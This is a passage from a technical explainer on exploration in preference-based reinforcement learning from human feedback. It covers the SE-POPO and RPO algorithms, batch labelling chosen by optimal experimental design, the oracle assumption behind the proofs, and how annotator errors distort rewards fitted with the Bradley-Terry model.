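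Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R) Scaling in RLHF Through Preference-Based Exploration*, address this exponential growth with R, the range of the rewards, using an algorithm called SE-POPO. They report that SE-POPO needed less data than methods with and without deliberate exploration, in two main applications of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and on public benchmarks.

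Removing the exponential factor would matter for tasks with clear milestones, such as fetching a key. If an annotator almost always prefers trajectories that include the key, the labels are very reliable, but the range of the rewards is large, so the older bounds are nearly useless. The agent often needs to learn only that fetching the key is worthwhile, not how much better it is.

The choice of opponent also affects how informative each label is. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a label between two equally good trajectories carries about 5,500 times as much information about the size of their difference as a label between two that differ by 10 points. RPO compares each new policy with the previous one, so many of its pairs should be close as learning settles down, but its bound still uses the worst case. However, close pairs are also the hardest for people to judge, and people's errors on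 them may not follow the Bradley-Terry model.

### Labelling in batches

RPO requires a label in every round, so the annotator would have to be available throughout training. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues therefore analyse a second algorithm that collects trajectory pairs in batches before requesting labels. It uses lazy updates, meaning it doesn't revise the reward and the policy after every label, so several people can label pairs in parallel.

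The algorithm also selects the pairs by optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics concerned with choosing the most informative measurements. A common rule picks the pair with the largest value of

$$x^{\top} V^{-1} x$$

In the earlier example, a pair that differs only in the key scores 1/101, or about 0.01, and a pair that differs only in the treasure scores 1. The rule would choose the treasure pair, because the learner would learn something from its label that it would not learn from another comparison of keys. Christiano and colleagues chose pairs by disagreement between reward models. This rule is a more principled version of that method because it accounts for the comparisons the learner has already made.

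A method for choosing comparisons can only select from pairs of trajectories in the batch. If no trajectory includes the treasure, the treasure feature is zero in every pair, and no comparison can reveal its weight. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues make the same point when they contrast reinforcement learning, where an agent must reach states before it can ask about them, with simpler problems in which a learner may compare any two options.

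In experiments, RPO was competitive with reinforcement learning from a known reward. The batch algorithm performed about as well as RPO while using far fewer comparisons.

### What the proofs assume

The assumption that matters most for exploration is the oracle. For any weights, it must return a policy within a chosen distance of the best one, with high probability. Such algorithms exist for tabular problems and for environments with a suitable linear structure. The proof holds when one is available, but it relies on the oracle to do the difficult exploration. If the drawn weights reward only the treasure, the oracle has to solve the original sparse-reward task.

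The regret bound sums over two trajectories in each of the T rounds and doesn't count the episodes that the oracle runs. A task could therefore need few comparisons and still take a very large number of episodes.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues suggest PPO and SAC as practical choices for the oracle. Both work well on many tasks with dense rewards, but neither has such a guarantee when the policy is a deep network. In the experiments with LOPE, PPO failed to reach the goal of the ant maze in a reasonable time. RPO with PPO as its oracle could therefore draw the right weights in that maze and still not find the goal.

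| Part of the method | What the proof for RPO assumes | What happens with deep networks |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | A weighted sum of known features | A network has to learn its own features from the labels |
| Uncertainty | A region that contains the true weights with high probability | Disagreement between a few networks, which can all be wrong in the same way |
| Policy | An oracle that nearly solves any drawn task | PPO or SAC, which may never find a sparse reward |
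| Annotator | Follows the Bradley-Terry model with fixed weights | Makes slips and changes standards |

A small error in the preference model can cause a large error in the estimated weights. If an annotator answers at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, even an obvious winner gets only 95% of the votes. The Bradley-Terry formula used by RPO doesn't account for random answers, so fitting it to that 95% would give a difference of about 2.9 points, even if the true difference were 20. The two trajectories would still be in the right order, but a policy that has to weigh a large, distant reward against many small ones also depends on the sizes of the differences.

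The proof also defines the best policy by the annotator's reward, not the environment's. An annotator who consistently prefers trajectories that end beside the locked door fully satisfies the preference model, so RPO would be guaranteed to learn to wait there.
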